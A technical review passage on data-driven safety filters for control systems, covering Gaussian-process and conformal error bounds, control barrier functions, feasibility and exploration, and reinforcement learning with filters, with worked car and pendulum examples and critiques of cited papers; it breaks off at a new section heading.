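Data can show that a value of B is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the two readings of 0.5 and −0.5 are exact, the norm is at least 2.06, and further readings can only raise that minimum. The residual could still oscillate between readings, however many there are, so any upper estimate needs an extra assumption about its behavior there. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. It notes that an earlier extrapolation method lacked statistical guarantees and required noise-free, evenly spaced samples. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples accumulate, but still describes a concrete bound as rarely available in practice.

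The norm may also be infinite. Capone and colleagues use squared-exponential kernels, the type in the car example, to learn the dynamics of a car whose rolling resistance is quadratic in speed. Jagtap and colleagues use one for a jet engine with cubic dynamics. But the function space of this kernel contains no polynomial except zero, not even a nonzero constant, so no finite B exists for these systems or for the constant slope in the earlier sections. Jagtap and colleagues infer from the continuity of the dynamics that the norm is finite. However, continuity only ensures that functions in the space can approximate the dynamics as closely as desired on a bounded region, and here their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves. A proof could cover the polynomial by replacing it with a nearby function in the space and adding the small difference to the error bound, but neither paper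 does this.

One solution is to keep the Bayesian view, in which the residual is a random draw from the GP, and derive a uniform bound from that. The 2025 review on model predictive control presents this as the main alternative. Its advantage is greatest for smooth kernels, because the RKHS is then much smaller than the set of functions the prior allows. However, the 95 percent probability then applies to residuals drawn from the prior. A particular car on a particular road has one residual, and whether it resembles a typical draw depends on the kernel the engineer chose.

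### Separate budgets for the barrier and the drift

If h also contains learned quantities, the guarantee has to cover errors in h as well as errors in the dynamics. Leung and Paré (2025) treat such a case in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a machine by the energy it stores and the way its parts exchange that energy. They learn the energy function from data and take the exchange, the friction and the effect of the input as known. Their barrier subtracts a multiple of the kinetic energy from the original safety requirement, so an error in the learned energy changes both the safe set and the predicted motion.

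They give each error its own failure probability. With a probability of at least 1 − η_ptB, the true energies lie within a band around the GP's prediction. The filter evaluates h at the worst point of the band, which yields a smaller safe set inside the true one. With a probability of at least 1 − η_dr, the true drift lies inside an ellipsoid around the predicted drift at every state, and the filter then keeps the machine in the smaller set. By the union bound, both hold with a probability of at least

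1 − (η_dr + η_ptB).

Two budgets of 0.05 therefore give a guaranteed probability of 90 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. Leung and Paré also show trajectories for budgets of 0.5 each, which leave the filter more freedom. The guaranteed probability is then zero, so the theorem does not imply any safety observed with that setting.

In repeated simulations of a mass on a spring, with 20 noisy observations for training, the rate of violations rose with the total budget and was more sensitive to the barrier budget than to the drift budget. An engineer who wants the most freedom for a given total may therefore do better with an uneven split, at least on this system. More training data reduced the violations.

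The theorem requires both bounds to hold uniformly over the states, but the multiplier that Leung and Paré start from, √(2 ln(1/η)), is pointwise. To make it uniform, they propose covering the region with finitely many points, applying the union bound to those points, and using the function's smoothness between them. For η = 0.05, the pointwise multiplier is 2.45. With 1,000 covering points, it rises to √(2 ln(1,000/0.05)), or 4.45, before any allowance for the gaps between points. For the drift ellipsoid, the probability also depends on the number of state components, and the pointwise multiplier gives exactly 95 percent with two components but only 80 percent with four.

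### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on data it did not train on to set the width of the next interval, and it needs neither a kernel nor a norm bound. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the split version, in which the user sets aside n measurements, calculates the model's absolute error on each, and takes the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error as the half-width for a target probability of 1 − α. With 99 errors and a target of 95 percent, that is the 95th smallest. With fewer than 19 errors, the 95 percent interval is infinite.

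The method requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data, including the new point, is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds however inaccurate the model is, although an inaccurate model produces wide intervals.

The 95 percent is an average over the states that the data come from. If the car drives at 30 m/s only 5 percent of the time, the interval could fail every time at that speed and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. The guarantee also covers only one new measurement, not a whole trajectory, so the problem with 1,000 steps applies here too.

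Data from a running machine are not exchangeable either. Each state follows from the last, the dynamics may change, and the filter itself affects which states come next. Barber and colleagues give recent errors more weight, for example wᵢ = ρ^(n+1−i) with ρ below 1, and take a weighted quantile in which the unknown new error has weight 1 and counts as infinite. They prove that the loss of coverage is at most

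Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here Z is the whole data sequence and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new point and point i swapped. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the swap does not change the distribution and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. The loss is zero for exchangeable data. A sharper version compares only the sequences of errors, which usually differ less.

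Suppose the distance is 0.001 for the latest measurement and grows by 0.001 with each step back. With 1,000 equally weighted measurements, the loss may reach 50 percentage points. With a long record, the loss is at most about 10 points for ρ = 0.99 and about 1 point for ρ = 0.9. But faster forgetting leaves fewer errors to calibrate on. With ρ = 0.9, the infinite error has a tenth of the total weight, so any target above 90 percent produces an infinite interval.

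On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below a 90 percent target for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. The theorem requires the user to fix the weights before seeing the data. It holds for any joint distribution, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that coverage suffers if points distributed differently from the new one receive high weight. A filter cannot subtract this lost coverage from its stated confidence, because a single run does not reveal how much the distributions differ.

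### Whether filters account for the lost coverage

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decaying weights to bound the error of a neural network that learns the residual during operation. It states that the interval covers the true residual with probability at least 1 − α, without the loss term, and then applies the same 1 − α to the safety of the controller at all times. Neither step follows from the theorem on weighted conformal prediction. Omitting the loss term requires exchangeable data, which the paper itself calls too strong an assumption for its time series, and the claim about safety extends a guarantee for one prediction to a whole run.

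In simulation, Pan and colleagues set a coverage target of 60 percent because higher targets made the controller too conservative at the start. Over six combinations of disturbance and obstacles, the version that learned online covered the true residual between 56.9 and 67.3 percent of the time, missing the target in three. The shortfalls were small on average, but most of the missing coverage fell in roughly the first 10 seconds, when the model had seen little data and the filter's margin mattered most. The researchers recommend collecting enough data before training the first model.

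The robot never entered an obstacle in these simulations, even though the bound failed about 40 percent of the time. This is a good result for the controller, but it only weakly supports the guarantee, because something other than the coverage must have kept the robot safe.

Pan and colleagues also derive a wider interval from errors in the predicted state, using limits on how fast the residual and the trajectory can change. This interval covered the residual 65.7 to 99.1 percent of the time, above the target in every case. With one obstacle and a disturbance that pulled the robot towards it, the robot's average distance from the obstacle's surface rose from 0.16 to 1.10 metres. The wider interval covers the residual more often because its margin is larger, but it still omits the loss term.

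Other filters offer a different guarantee. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) acknowledges that states and actions along a trajectory are not exchangeable. Its filter uses a learned value function in place of h. After each step, it compares the predicted safety value with the one calculated from the new observation and adjusts the threshold at which it switches to a safe policy. This limits the average rate, over time, of actions that the learned function classes as unsafe. The limit suits data that drift, but a rate of 5 percent over 1,000 steps permits 50 such actions in a row, and the classification depends on the accuracy of the learned function.

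Calibration data can also be collected in a way that makes exchangeability plausible. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) takes one randomly chosen state from each of many separate trajectories. It then simulates the safe policy from each state and records the safety value achieved, so each prediction covers the whole manoeuvre that follows, not just the next step. This requires one trajectory per calibration point, and at least 19 for a finite interval at 95 percent. The guarantee also assumes that later trajectories resemble the calibration ones. If the calibrated filter switches to the safe policy earlier than the filter that produced the data, the machine will visit different states, and the coverage may change again.

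## Uncertain input effects, infeasible filters and collecting data in time

So far the filter has known exactly what a command does. A real brake does not deliver exactly the deceleration that the controller requests, because worn pads, a wet road or a heavy load can all weaken it. For the car, the equation for the speed becomes

v' = ba + d,

where a is the commanded acceleration and b is the brake gain, which also applies to the throttle. The earlier examples had b = 1.

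### An uncertain brake gain

At 20 m/s and 40 metres, with γ = 1, the barrier condition is now −6 − 1.8(ba + d) ≥ −4, or

ba ≤ −1.11 − d.

Suppose d = 0 and b is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The filter has to allow for the weakest possible brakes, so the required command changes from −1.11 to −1.11/0.8 = −1.39 m/s². If b could be as low as 0.2, the command would be −5.56 m/s². If b might be zero, the filter cannot certify any command, because the brakes might have no effect.

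An error in d adds a fixed amount to the margin, which harder braking can cover, but an error in b is multiplied by the command, so the margin grows as the car brakes harder. If the estimated gain is b̂ with an error bound e_b, each extra 1 m/s² of commanded braking adds only b̂ − e_b to the guaranteed deceleration, so braking harder no longer helps once e_b reaches b̂.

### From a QP to an SOCP

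In the general case, Castañeda and colleagues learn only the error in h' instead of the full dynamics. This error is a single number, however many states the machine has. If f and g are the true dynamics and f₀ and g₀ the nominal model, it equals

Δ(x, u) = (L_f h − L_f₀ h) + (L_g h − L_g₀ h)u.

The first part does not depend on the input and the second is proportional to it. For the car, Δ = −1.8(d + (b − 1)a). They build this structure into the GP with a kernel that they call the affine dot-product kernel:

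k((x, u), (w, v)) = k₀(x, w) + u₁k₁(x, w)v₁ + … + u_m k_m(x, w)v_m.

Here (x, u) and (w, v) are two state-input pairs. The kernel k₀ describes how the drift error varies from state to state, and each of the other kernels describes how the effect of one input varies from state to state.

Let y be the column (1, u). The kernel value between a query and a past measurement is linear in the query's y. The GP mean is a weighted sum of such values, so it is also linear in y and has the form m(x)ᵀy. The variance formula contains k(q, q), which is quadratic in y, minus a product of kernel values that is quadratic too. The variance therefore has the form yᵀS(x)y, where the matrix S depends on the state and the data but not on u. The tightened condition becomes

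L_f₀ h + L_g₀ h u + m(x)ᵀy − β√(yᵀS(x)y) ≥ −γh.

The square root is the length of a vector whose entries are linear in u, and the constraint keeps that length below a linear function of u. This is a second-order cone constraint, so the filter becomes a second-order cone program (SOCP). The SOCP is still convex, but unlike the single-constraint QP, it generally needs a numerical solver.

Castañeda and colleagues also prove that the filtered input is a locally Lipschitz function of the state wherever the feasibility test below succeeds. The invariance theorem depends on this property, and they know of no earlier proof for SOCP filters with an arbitrary number of inputs.

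### A test for feasibility

The SOCP can have no solution, as in the car with a possible b of zero. Castañeda and colleagues use a test that detects this danger from the data alone. Let w be the estimate of L_g h, the effect of the inputs on h', including the learned correction. Let Σ be the part of S that belongs to the inputs, without its first row and column. Suppose the filter applies an input of size α in the direction of a unit vector e, with the sign that makes h rise according to the estimate. For large α, the certified value of h' grows by about

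|wᵀe| − β√(eᵀΣe)

for each unit of α. If this is positive for some direction, a large enough input in that direction will always meet the condition. Squaring both terms turns the requirement into eᵀ(β²Σ − wwᵀ)e < 0. Some direction satisfies this exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of β²Σ − wwᵀ is negative, and the corresponding eigenvector is then a usable backup direction.

With one input there is only one direction, so the test reduces to b̂ > βσ_b, which means the estimated gain must exceed its error bound.

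The filter can be feasible even when the test fails. Suppose the car's GP has no data, and its prior standard deviations are 1 m/s² for d and 0.5 for b, with b̂ = 1 and β = 2. The test fails because b̂ = βσ_b = 1. At 20 m/s, the filter can still certify a command when h is above 6 metres, because it is allowed to let h fall quickly there, but it cannot certify any command when h is 6 metres or below. If the car starts 100 metres behind, where h = 64, the SOCP itself therefore gives no warning until the car needs to brake.

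Passing the test does not guarantee a practical command either. The table continues this example at v = 20 and z = 40, where h = 4. The noise variance is 0.01, and all readings are taken at 20 m/s and match the nominal model exactly.

| Readings | σ of the gain | Test | Weakest certified braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Fails | None |
| 100 with a command of +1 m/s² | 0.45 | Passes | −19 m/s² |
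| The same 100, plus one with a command of 0 | 0.10 | Passes | −1.62 m/s² |
| Only one, with a command of −6 m/s² | 0.16 | Passes | −2.29 m/s² |

The eigenvalue test assumes unlimited inputs, so the second row passes although −19 m/s² is nearly twice the acceleration of gravity.

### Why cruising data may say little about braking

The hundred readings at +1 m/s² determine the sum b + d almost perfectly, but they cannot be used to tell a strong engine from a downhill slope, and more readings at +1 m/s² would not help. A cruise control produces roughly this kind of data on an open road, where it holds a steady speed with a nearly constant command. The filter is inactive there, and the controller's objective gives it no reason to brake hard.

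The problem is worse with several inputs. Suppose the engine and the brakes have separate gains, each with its own kernel. Then no number of readings taken with the brakes off changes the estimate of the brake gain. In general, a GP that learns only from a performance-driven controller becomes accurate in the input directions that the controller uses, which may not include the safe direction.

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* that a reading with zero input cannot improve the estimate of the gain, even when added to an existing data set. This is true only if none of the existing readings nearby had a nonzero input. In the third row of the table, a single coasting reading reduces σ from 0.45 to 0.10 because it determines d, which lets the filter estimate b from the other hundred readings.

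### Probing before the test fails

Castañeda and colleagues avoid infeasibility by taking measurements in the backup direction while that direction is still available. Their algorithm computes the smallest eigenvalue at every step. While the eigenvalue is below a threshold set slightly below zero, the SOCP chooses the command, and the algorithm adds a measurement to the data at regular intervals. When the eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the algorithm applies an input along the eigenvector, measures the response and updates the GP. In the car example, the car brakes briefly, even if the road ahead is clear.

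The eigenvalue is still negative at that moment, so the burst itself meets the tightened condition if it is large enough. Afterward the variance in the backup direction is smaller, and the eigenvalue falls again. The theorem concludes that the machine stays in the safe set with a probability of at least 1 − δ, including in regions where it has no previous data. Besides the error bound, it assumes that:

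- h is a valid CBF for the true machine.
- The eigenvalue is negative at the start, which takes a good nominal model or a few readings near the initial state.
- The inputs affect h directly at every state, and the estimated effect w never becomes zero.
- The new estimate after a burst does not cancel the old backup direction.
- The functions in the SOCP are twice continuously differentiable in the state.

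In their cruise-control simulation, both the mass and the rolling resistance are uncertain. The car starts at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind the front car, with a target speed of 24 m/s. A filter using only the nominal model let the car violate the safe distance. A GP filter that took readings only at regular intervals also failed, because the eigenvalue soon became positive and the SOCP had no solution when the car got close enough to need one. With the bursts of braking, the car stayed in the safe set without any prior data. It also stayed safe, without needing any bursts, when the filter had an informative data set from the start.

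Both GP filters use the same kind of model and condition, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of the probing. However, the comparison comes from one simulated scenario with a single input. Another drawback of the method is that the car occasionally brakes for no reason its passengers could see.

### How large the probe has to be

The proof has a weak point in the size of the burst. It shows that the variance in the backup direction goes to zero as the input grows, and then chooses an input large enough to make the eigenvalue negative. Real brakes have a limit. With the priors from the example, one reading at a command of size a leaves a gain variance of

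0.2525/(1.01 + 0.25a²).

Braking at 6 m/s² reduces σ_b to 0.16, which passes the test for β = 2. But for a multiplier β of about 1,150, which their formula gave earlier, σ_b would have to be below 1/1,150, so the car would need to brake at about 1,160 m/s², more than a hundred times the acceleration of gravity. Several weaker bursts could replace one strong one, but the proof covers only a single update. The error bound that the theorem relies on also holds only for inputs from a bounded set, so an engineer cannot make the burst arbitrarily strong and keep the same bound.

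The proof treats the eigenvalue as a continuous function of the state between updates, so the eigenvalue cannot skip the values between the threshold and zero. A computer that checks it only at intervals might miss those values entirely. Castañeda and colleagues also guarantee a unique trajectory only for some positive length of time, with no lower limit on that length.

Lederer and colleagues raise similar objections to earlier event-triggered filters, which collect data only when the model becomes too uncertain. Some of these filters may need arbitrarily large inputs, and their proofs do not rule out Zeno behaviour, meaning infinitely many updates in a finite time, which a computer cannot carry out.

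Their own method applies to systems of the form

x' = Ax + B(f(x) + g(x)u),

where the matrix A and the vector B are known, u is a single input, and g is unknown but always above some positive number. They require the estimate of g to exceed its error bound, which is the same as b̂ > βσ_b in the car. When this ratio approaches 1, an excitation filter increases the input in the safe direction and the GP takes a new reading. They derive a finite formula for the input this requires, and prove that a minimum time passes between updates. They also extend the method to computers that hold each command for a fixed time, by adding a margin for what happens between samples and triggering the updates early. Their demonstration is again a simulated cruise control.

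The ratio condition also lets Lederer and colleagues determine in advance which sign of u matters in the margin, which contains the absolute value of u. The filter is then a QP again, even though the gain is uncertain. However, the method extends to several inputs only if each has its own separate gain, and the error bound assumes that f and g are random draws from the GP's prior.

### Exploring after the filter becomes infeasible

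The probing algorithm needs a backup direction from the beginning, but the method of Capone and colleagues does not. Their GP may start with a mean of zero for the entire dynamics, so the filter starts with no information about what any input does, and there is no backup controller. They let the filter become infeasible and then explore quickly enough to restore feasibility before the machine leaves the safe set.

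For each input, the GP gives a lower and an upper confidence bound on h':

(∂h/∂x)μ(x, u) ± L_h β s(x, u).

L_h is the largest possible slope of h, and s² is the sum of the variances of the predicted state components. The filter is an SOCP that requires the lower bound to be at least −α(h) + ε/2, where the constant ε is a feasibility margin. Capone and colleagues assume that at every state some allowed input achieves h' ≥ −α(h) + ε on the true system, and that the engineer knows ε.

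When no input can push the lower bound on h' above −α(h) + ε/2, the algorithm switches to the input with the highest upper bound. It applies this input for a time Δt, records a noisy measurement of x', updates the GP and checks again. If h' is close to its upper bound, the machine moves away from danger. Otherwise, the measurement lowers the bound and improves the next choice. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which a player looks for the best of many options with unknown payoffs, also choose the option with the highest upper bound.

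The number of exploratory readings is limited for the following reason. As long as the bounds hold, the upper bound of the chosen input is at least as high as the best true h', and so at least −α(h) + ε. Its lower bound is at most −α(h) + ε/2, because the filter is infeasible. The gap between the two, 2L_hβs, is therefore at least ε/2. So each exploratory reading is taken where the model is still quite uncertain. But the information gain limits the sum of s² over all readings, so the GP runs out of inputs this uncertain after a finite number. Capone and colleagues show that the filter is feasible throughout the safe set after N readings if

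N > 32β²L_h² Γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σₙ²)),

where Γ is the total information gain over the state components for N readings, and σₙ is the noise level.

None of the exploratory commands is certified. Capone and colleagues expect them to be acceptable because each is the safest input under an optimistic view of the uncertainty. With a zero-mean model, that view contains no information about direction before the first reading. The upper bound for the car then depends only on the size of the command, so full throttle looks as promising as full braking. If the car accelerates at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, h falls by about 1.7 metres in 0.1 s, but by less than 0.2 millimetres in 10 microseconds. The method's safety therefore depends on how quickly it can correct a bad command.

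### The two simulations

Capone and colleagues test the method on a cruise control system and a quadrotor, both with Δt = 10⁻⁵ s. In each case they use 10 initial data points, but only to fit the kernel's parameters.

The cruise control follows the same rule, z ≥ 1.8v, with a desired speed of 24 m/s and no prior model of the dynamics. h stayed positive throughout the 100-second simulation. The filter was often infeasible at the start, which caused frequent exploration, but after about 6 seconds it had enough data to remain feasible.

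For the quadrotor, the filter was given only the relations between positions, orientations and their rates of change. It had to learn the effect of thrust, which varied near the ground. One barrier concerned the altitude and another the position, speed and tilt, and the exploratory inputs alternated between them. The filter regained feasibility about 2 seconds into the 50-second simulation, and the quadrotor then hovered in place. The thrust was nominally limited, but the limit on thrust acceleration was 15,000, about 1,500 times the value of 9.81 used for gravity. A drone with that much thrust can recover from almost any mistake, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the filter would perform with real motors.

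They also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at each of several sampling rates, comparing their choice of inputs with random ones. At low rates, both methods sometimes left the safe set, but random exploration did so more often, which supports using the upper confidence bound.

### How fast the readings must come

The theorem should specify how small Δt has to be. In the preprint, the condition reads

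Δt > ε/(L_α L_h L_x' N),

where L_α is the largest slope of α and L_x' is the highest speed at which the state can change. Taken literally, this would allow readings as rare as one likes, although the paper says elsewhere that a high sampling frequency guarantees safety. The appendix settles the matter. Between two readings, α(h) can fall by at most L_α L_h L_x' Δt, and the algorithm has to fit N readings into a fall from ε/2 to zero. The proof therefore needs

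Δt < ε/(2L_α L_h L_x' N).

The printed inequality is reversed and lacks a factor of 2. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same method, supports the corrected direction. It sets the time step by dividing the current value of h by the number of readings still needed and by limits on how fast h can change.

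The corrected condition requires a very small Δt. For the car with γ = 1, L_h is 2.06. If ε = 1, the noise level is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.54 as in the earlier comparison and the information gain is 10 for each of the two state components, then N is about 1,400. With speeds of up to 23.8 m/s and accelerations of up to 6 m/s², the state changes at a rate of at most 15.2, so Δt has to be below about 11 microseconds. A higher information gain would lower this limit further.

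This is close to the 10 microseconds used in the simulations, but Capone and colleagues did not calculate that value from the theorem. They write in their 2023 paper that the theorem's number of readings can be very conservative, and that the chosen sampling rate is high for many practical applications. In practice, a machine visits only part of its safe set, so it may need far fewer readings than the theorem allows for.

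The GP learns from measurements of x', which includes the car's acceleration. If the car calculated its acceleration from two speed readings 10 microseconds apart, an error of 0.001 m/s in one of them would change the result by 100 m/s². The car would need a sensor that measures acceleration directly, with independent noise in each reading, at close to 100,000 readings per second.

### Where the feasibility margin comes from

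N grows with 1/ε² and the permitted time step shrinks with ε³. Halving ε to 0.5 in the car example would quadruple the readings and reduce the time step to about 1.4 microseconds, even if the information gain stayed the same. The engineer also has to know ε before knowing the dynamics.

The 2023 paper shows how to obtain one. If h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with α(h) = γh on a somewhat larger region, then h + ε/γ satisfies it with a margin of ε. The filter then protects the larger set where h ≥ −ε/γ. For the car with γ = 1 and ε = 1, the guaranteed gap would be a metre shorter than the rule requires. The engineer can compensate by adding a metre to the original rule, as long as the condition still holds in the enlarged set.

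### Barriers that the input affects only indirectly

*Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) applies the SOCP to barriers of high relative degree, such as a fixed minimum gap between two cars. The high-order condition contains several derivatives of h, and the model error affects each one. Aali and Liu prove that these errors add up linearly if and only if the functions in the construction are linear, as with the constants k₁ and k₂ earlier. A single GP can then learn the combined error, which is still affine in the input.

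They simulated a car that had to stay at least 30 metres behind the car in front. The following car's true mass was 3,300 kg, four times the nominal value, and the nominal model overestimated the front car's speed by 2 m/s. The car got too close with the nominal filter, but kept the minimum gap with the GP filter after it had learned from 119 samples. In a second simulation, an active suspension had to keep a car's body within 6 cm of its resting height on a rough road. The results were similar, with the GP filter learning from 174 samples.

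However, Aali and Liu collected the data by running the nominal filter until the system became unsafe, then adding data from further episodes until one finished without a violation. This is harmless in simulation, but on a real road the first episode could end in a crash. Their results show that a GP can repair a high-order filter once the data exist, but not how to collect the data safely.

Their sufficient condition for feasibility is also limited to machines with a single input. It requires a matrix like β²Σ − wwᵀ to be negative definite, meaning that all of its eigenvalues are negative, but at most one can be negative because wwᵀ has rank one. The test that Castañeda and colleagues use needs only one negative eigenvalue and works for any number of inputs.

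### The barrier must be valid for the true machine

All of these methods learn how the machine responds to its inputs, but they assume that h is a valid CBF for the true dynamics. If no allowed input can keep the real machine in the safe set, the filter cannot return a correct command.

The brake gain shows how this can happen. Suppose the brakes accept commands down to −6 m/s². On the boundary, where h = 0, the car needs

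14 − v + 1.8 × 6b ≥ 0.

With b = 1, this holds up to 24.8 m/s, so the rule z ≥ 1.8v is achievable at the desired speed of 24 m/s. With b = 0.8, it holds only up to 22.6 m/s, so a car with these weaker brakes that reaches the boundary at 24 m/s will leave the safe set whatever it does, even if its GP has learned the gain perfectly. Learning would reveal the problem only after the engineer had chosen the wrong safe set.

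Castañeda and colleagues call the assumption standard in this literature. They argue that many systems meet it if the engineer knows how the inputs act on the state, which is often clear from the mechanics. This is reasonable when inputs are unlimited, because any positive brake gain is enough if the brake input can be made large enough. Lederer and colleagues use the same reasoning to make the assumption easier to check. They require a barrier that is valid for the known part of the system with f = 0 and g = 1, and a positive lower bound on the true g. But their basic filter sets no limit on the input, and with limited brakes an engineer also has to know that g is large enough.

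Capone and colleagues need a stronger version, since their margin ε must hold for the true machine under its actual input limits. They suggest starting with a small region that is easy to control and enlarging it as data arrive, or imposing the worst case over several candidate barriers. Either approach requires some idea of the weakest plausible brakes before the car first drives. In the example, a designer who allows for b = 0.8 could cap the speed at 22.6 m/s and raise the cap once the measurements support a higher gain. Their published paper's abstract also makes the guarantee conditional on the true system lying in the kernel's function space, which, as noted earlier, is not the case for their simulated car.

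## Combining the filter with a reinforcement-learning policy

Unlike the fixed controllers in the examples so far, a reinforcement-learning policy changes as it trains. The policy chooses an action, a reward follows, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The filter must therefore work with a policy and a GP that both keep changing.

Cheng and colleagues combined the three parts in an algorithm called RL-CBF. At each time step of a training episode:

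1. The policy samples an action for the current state.
2. The filter solves a QP for the smallest correction that makes the total input meet the tightened condition and the input limits.
3. The machine executes the corrected action, and the algorithm records the states, the action and the reward.

After the episode, the algorithm fits the GP to the recorded residuals and updates the policy. The filter acts at every step, but its learned model of the dynamics changes only between episodes.

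### Learning from corrected actions

Suppose the car is again at 20 m/s with a 40-metre gap, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². The filter commands −1.11 m/s² instead, so the reward that follows is for braking, but a simple learning algorithm credits it to the proposed acceleration. Every proposal above −1.11 m/s² leads to the same command and therefore the same reward, so the algorithm cannot learn that proposing 6 m/s² is worse than proposing 1 m/s². The policy may keep proposing accelerations that the car never executes.

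*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to include a filter in training. An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment and look for the policy that works best with the filter in place, even if that policy is unsafe without it. The engineer can also treat the filter as part of the policy, so that the algorithm learns a safe policy.

Cheng and colleagues want each update to start from the actions that the machine executed. They add the corrections from all earlier iterations to the next proposal:

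u_k = policy output + corrections from iterations 0 to k − 1 + new correction.

In the car example, the first correction is −2.11 m/s². If the policy still outputs 1 m/s² in the next iteration, adding that correction makes the proposal −1.11 m/s², and the filter makes no further correction unless its condition has changed.

Calculating the past corrections exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving one QP for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a single neural network to predict the sum of these corrections from the state. An error in this network may slow learning, but the filter still checks the total action for safety.

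### The theorem and its slack variable

The QP contains a slack variable ε, which relaxes the barrier condition to

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(state) − ε.

A very large penalty, such as 10¹² per unit of ε, keeps the slack at zero whenever some allowed input satisfies the original condition. If no allowed input does, the filter returns the one that violates the condition least.

If the filter needs no slack anywhere in the safe set, the theorem states that the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, let ε_max be the most slack it needs there. The theorem then covers the larger set

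h ≥ −ε_max/η,

provided the filter needs no more than ε_max in the larger set either. The proof adds ε_max/η to both sides of the relaxed condition, which turns it into the ordinary barrier condition for h + ε_max/η.

The larger set may include states that the engineer wanted to exclude. With η = 0.1, a slack of 5 cm per step extends the set by half a metre. If h is the gap between two cars minus 2 metres, a slack of 20 cm per step extends the set to a gap of zero. The theorem does not bound ε_max in advance, and its probability comes from a pointwise interval, so that probability does not apply to a whole run.

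For TRPO, a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, the theorem also bounds how far the expected reward can fall between iterations. The bound contains the factor 2c/(1 − c)², where c is the discount applied to later rewards. This factor is 19,800 for c = 0.99, so the bound allows a large drop unless the policy changes very little. The bound applies to the controller before the newest correction is added, and Cheng and colleagues note that it may not hold once a network approximates the older corrections.

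### The pendulum and the five cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, in two simulations. The baselines were the same algorithms without a filter.

In the first simulation, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, with torques limited to ±15. Its true mass and length were both 1, but the nominal model used 1.4 for each. The filtered algorithms stayed within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best achievable reward. The unfiltered algorithms went far outside the safe set while learning, and only sometimes found a comparable controller. In a representative run for each filtered algorithm, the first policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the safe set, where the filter held it. Under the last policy, the filter no longer intervened.

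In the second simulation, the algorithm controlled the fourth car in a chain of five. The reward favoured low fuel use and penalized gaps of 3 metres or less, while the filter enforced a hard minimum of 2 metres. The nominal model left out friction and had slightly wrong figures for how the other drivers respond, and every car's acceleration was noisy. Neither TRPO nor DDPG violated the minimum gap when filtered, whereas almost all unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter, but DDPG failed to find a good policy with or without it.

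These simulations are good evidence that the filter can keep a poor policy safe, but they do not show why learning was faster. The filtered algorithms also had a nominal model, a GP and the network of past corrections, and no experiment removes these one at a time. Cheng and colleagues plot the largest angle and smallest gap per episode, but do not report the number of runs, how many violations the baselines had or how much slack the filter used. The cars could also accelerate and brake at up to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres per second squared, so the task would be much harder with real brakes.

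### The pendulum's residual depends on the torque

The theory behind RL-CBF assumes that the residual depends only on the state, but in the pendulum it also depends on the action. A torque u changes the angular acceleration by 3u/(ml²), where m is the mass and l the length. The true input gain is 3, which is 2.74 times the nominal gain of 3/(1.4 × 1.4²) = 1.09, so the residual contains the term 1.91u.

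This term is 28.6 rad/s² at the maximum torque. The error in the gravity term is at most about 3.6 rad/s² within the safe set, so most of the model error can come from the part the theory leaves out.

A GP that takes only the state as input cannot represent this error. When the pendulum is upright and at rest, a torque of 5 gives a residual of 9.5 rad/s², and a torque of −5 gives −9.5. With equal numbers of both readings, the GP predicts a residual near zero. Its standard deviation still shrinks with every reading, so its interval can be narrow and exclude the true residual for both torques.

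The GP can still predict well if the controller keeps applying similar torques in similar states, since the residual is then nearly a function of the state. But the prediction may be less accurate when the filter changes the action, which is when the filter matters most.

The direction of the error may also have helped. When the filter pushes the pendulum away from a limit, the uncorrected nominal model underestimates the push, so the real push is stronger than the condition requires. A torque towards the limit is also stronger than predicted, which is unsafe, but near the limit the filter mostly has to push away. If the nominal mass and length had been 0.6 instead of 1.4, a case Cheng and colleagues did not test, the real push would have been only 22 percent of the predicted one.

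OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, added its own version of the pendulum code in 2024. It also fits the GPs to the angle and angular velocity alone, although the errors they learn include the effect of the torque, and it never corrects the input gain. It does not reproduce the original experiment, because it calculates the residuals with a mass and length of 2 but adds the learned correction to a model that uses 1 for both.

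OmniSafe's version of RL-CBF for on-policy algorithms such as TRPO filters the policy's average action and then adds random exploration noise, so the pendulum may receive a torque that the filter never checked. The published RL-CBF algorithm instead filters the sampled action, which already includes the noise.

The mismatch does not affect the car chain, because the nominal model has the correct input gain for the controlled car. For the pendulum, a consistent method would need a GP that takes both state and action as inputs, such as one with the affine kernel from the previous section, and the filter would become an SOCP.

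### Differentiating through the filter

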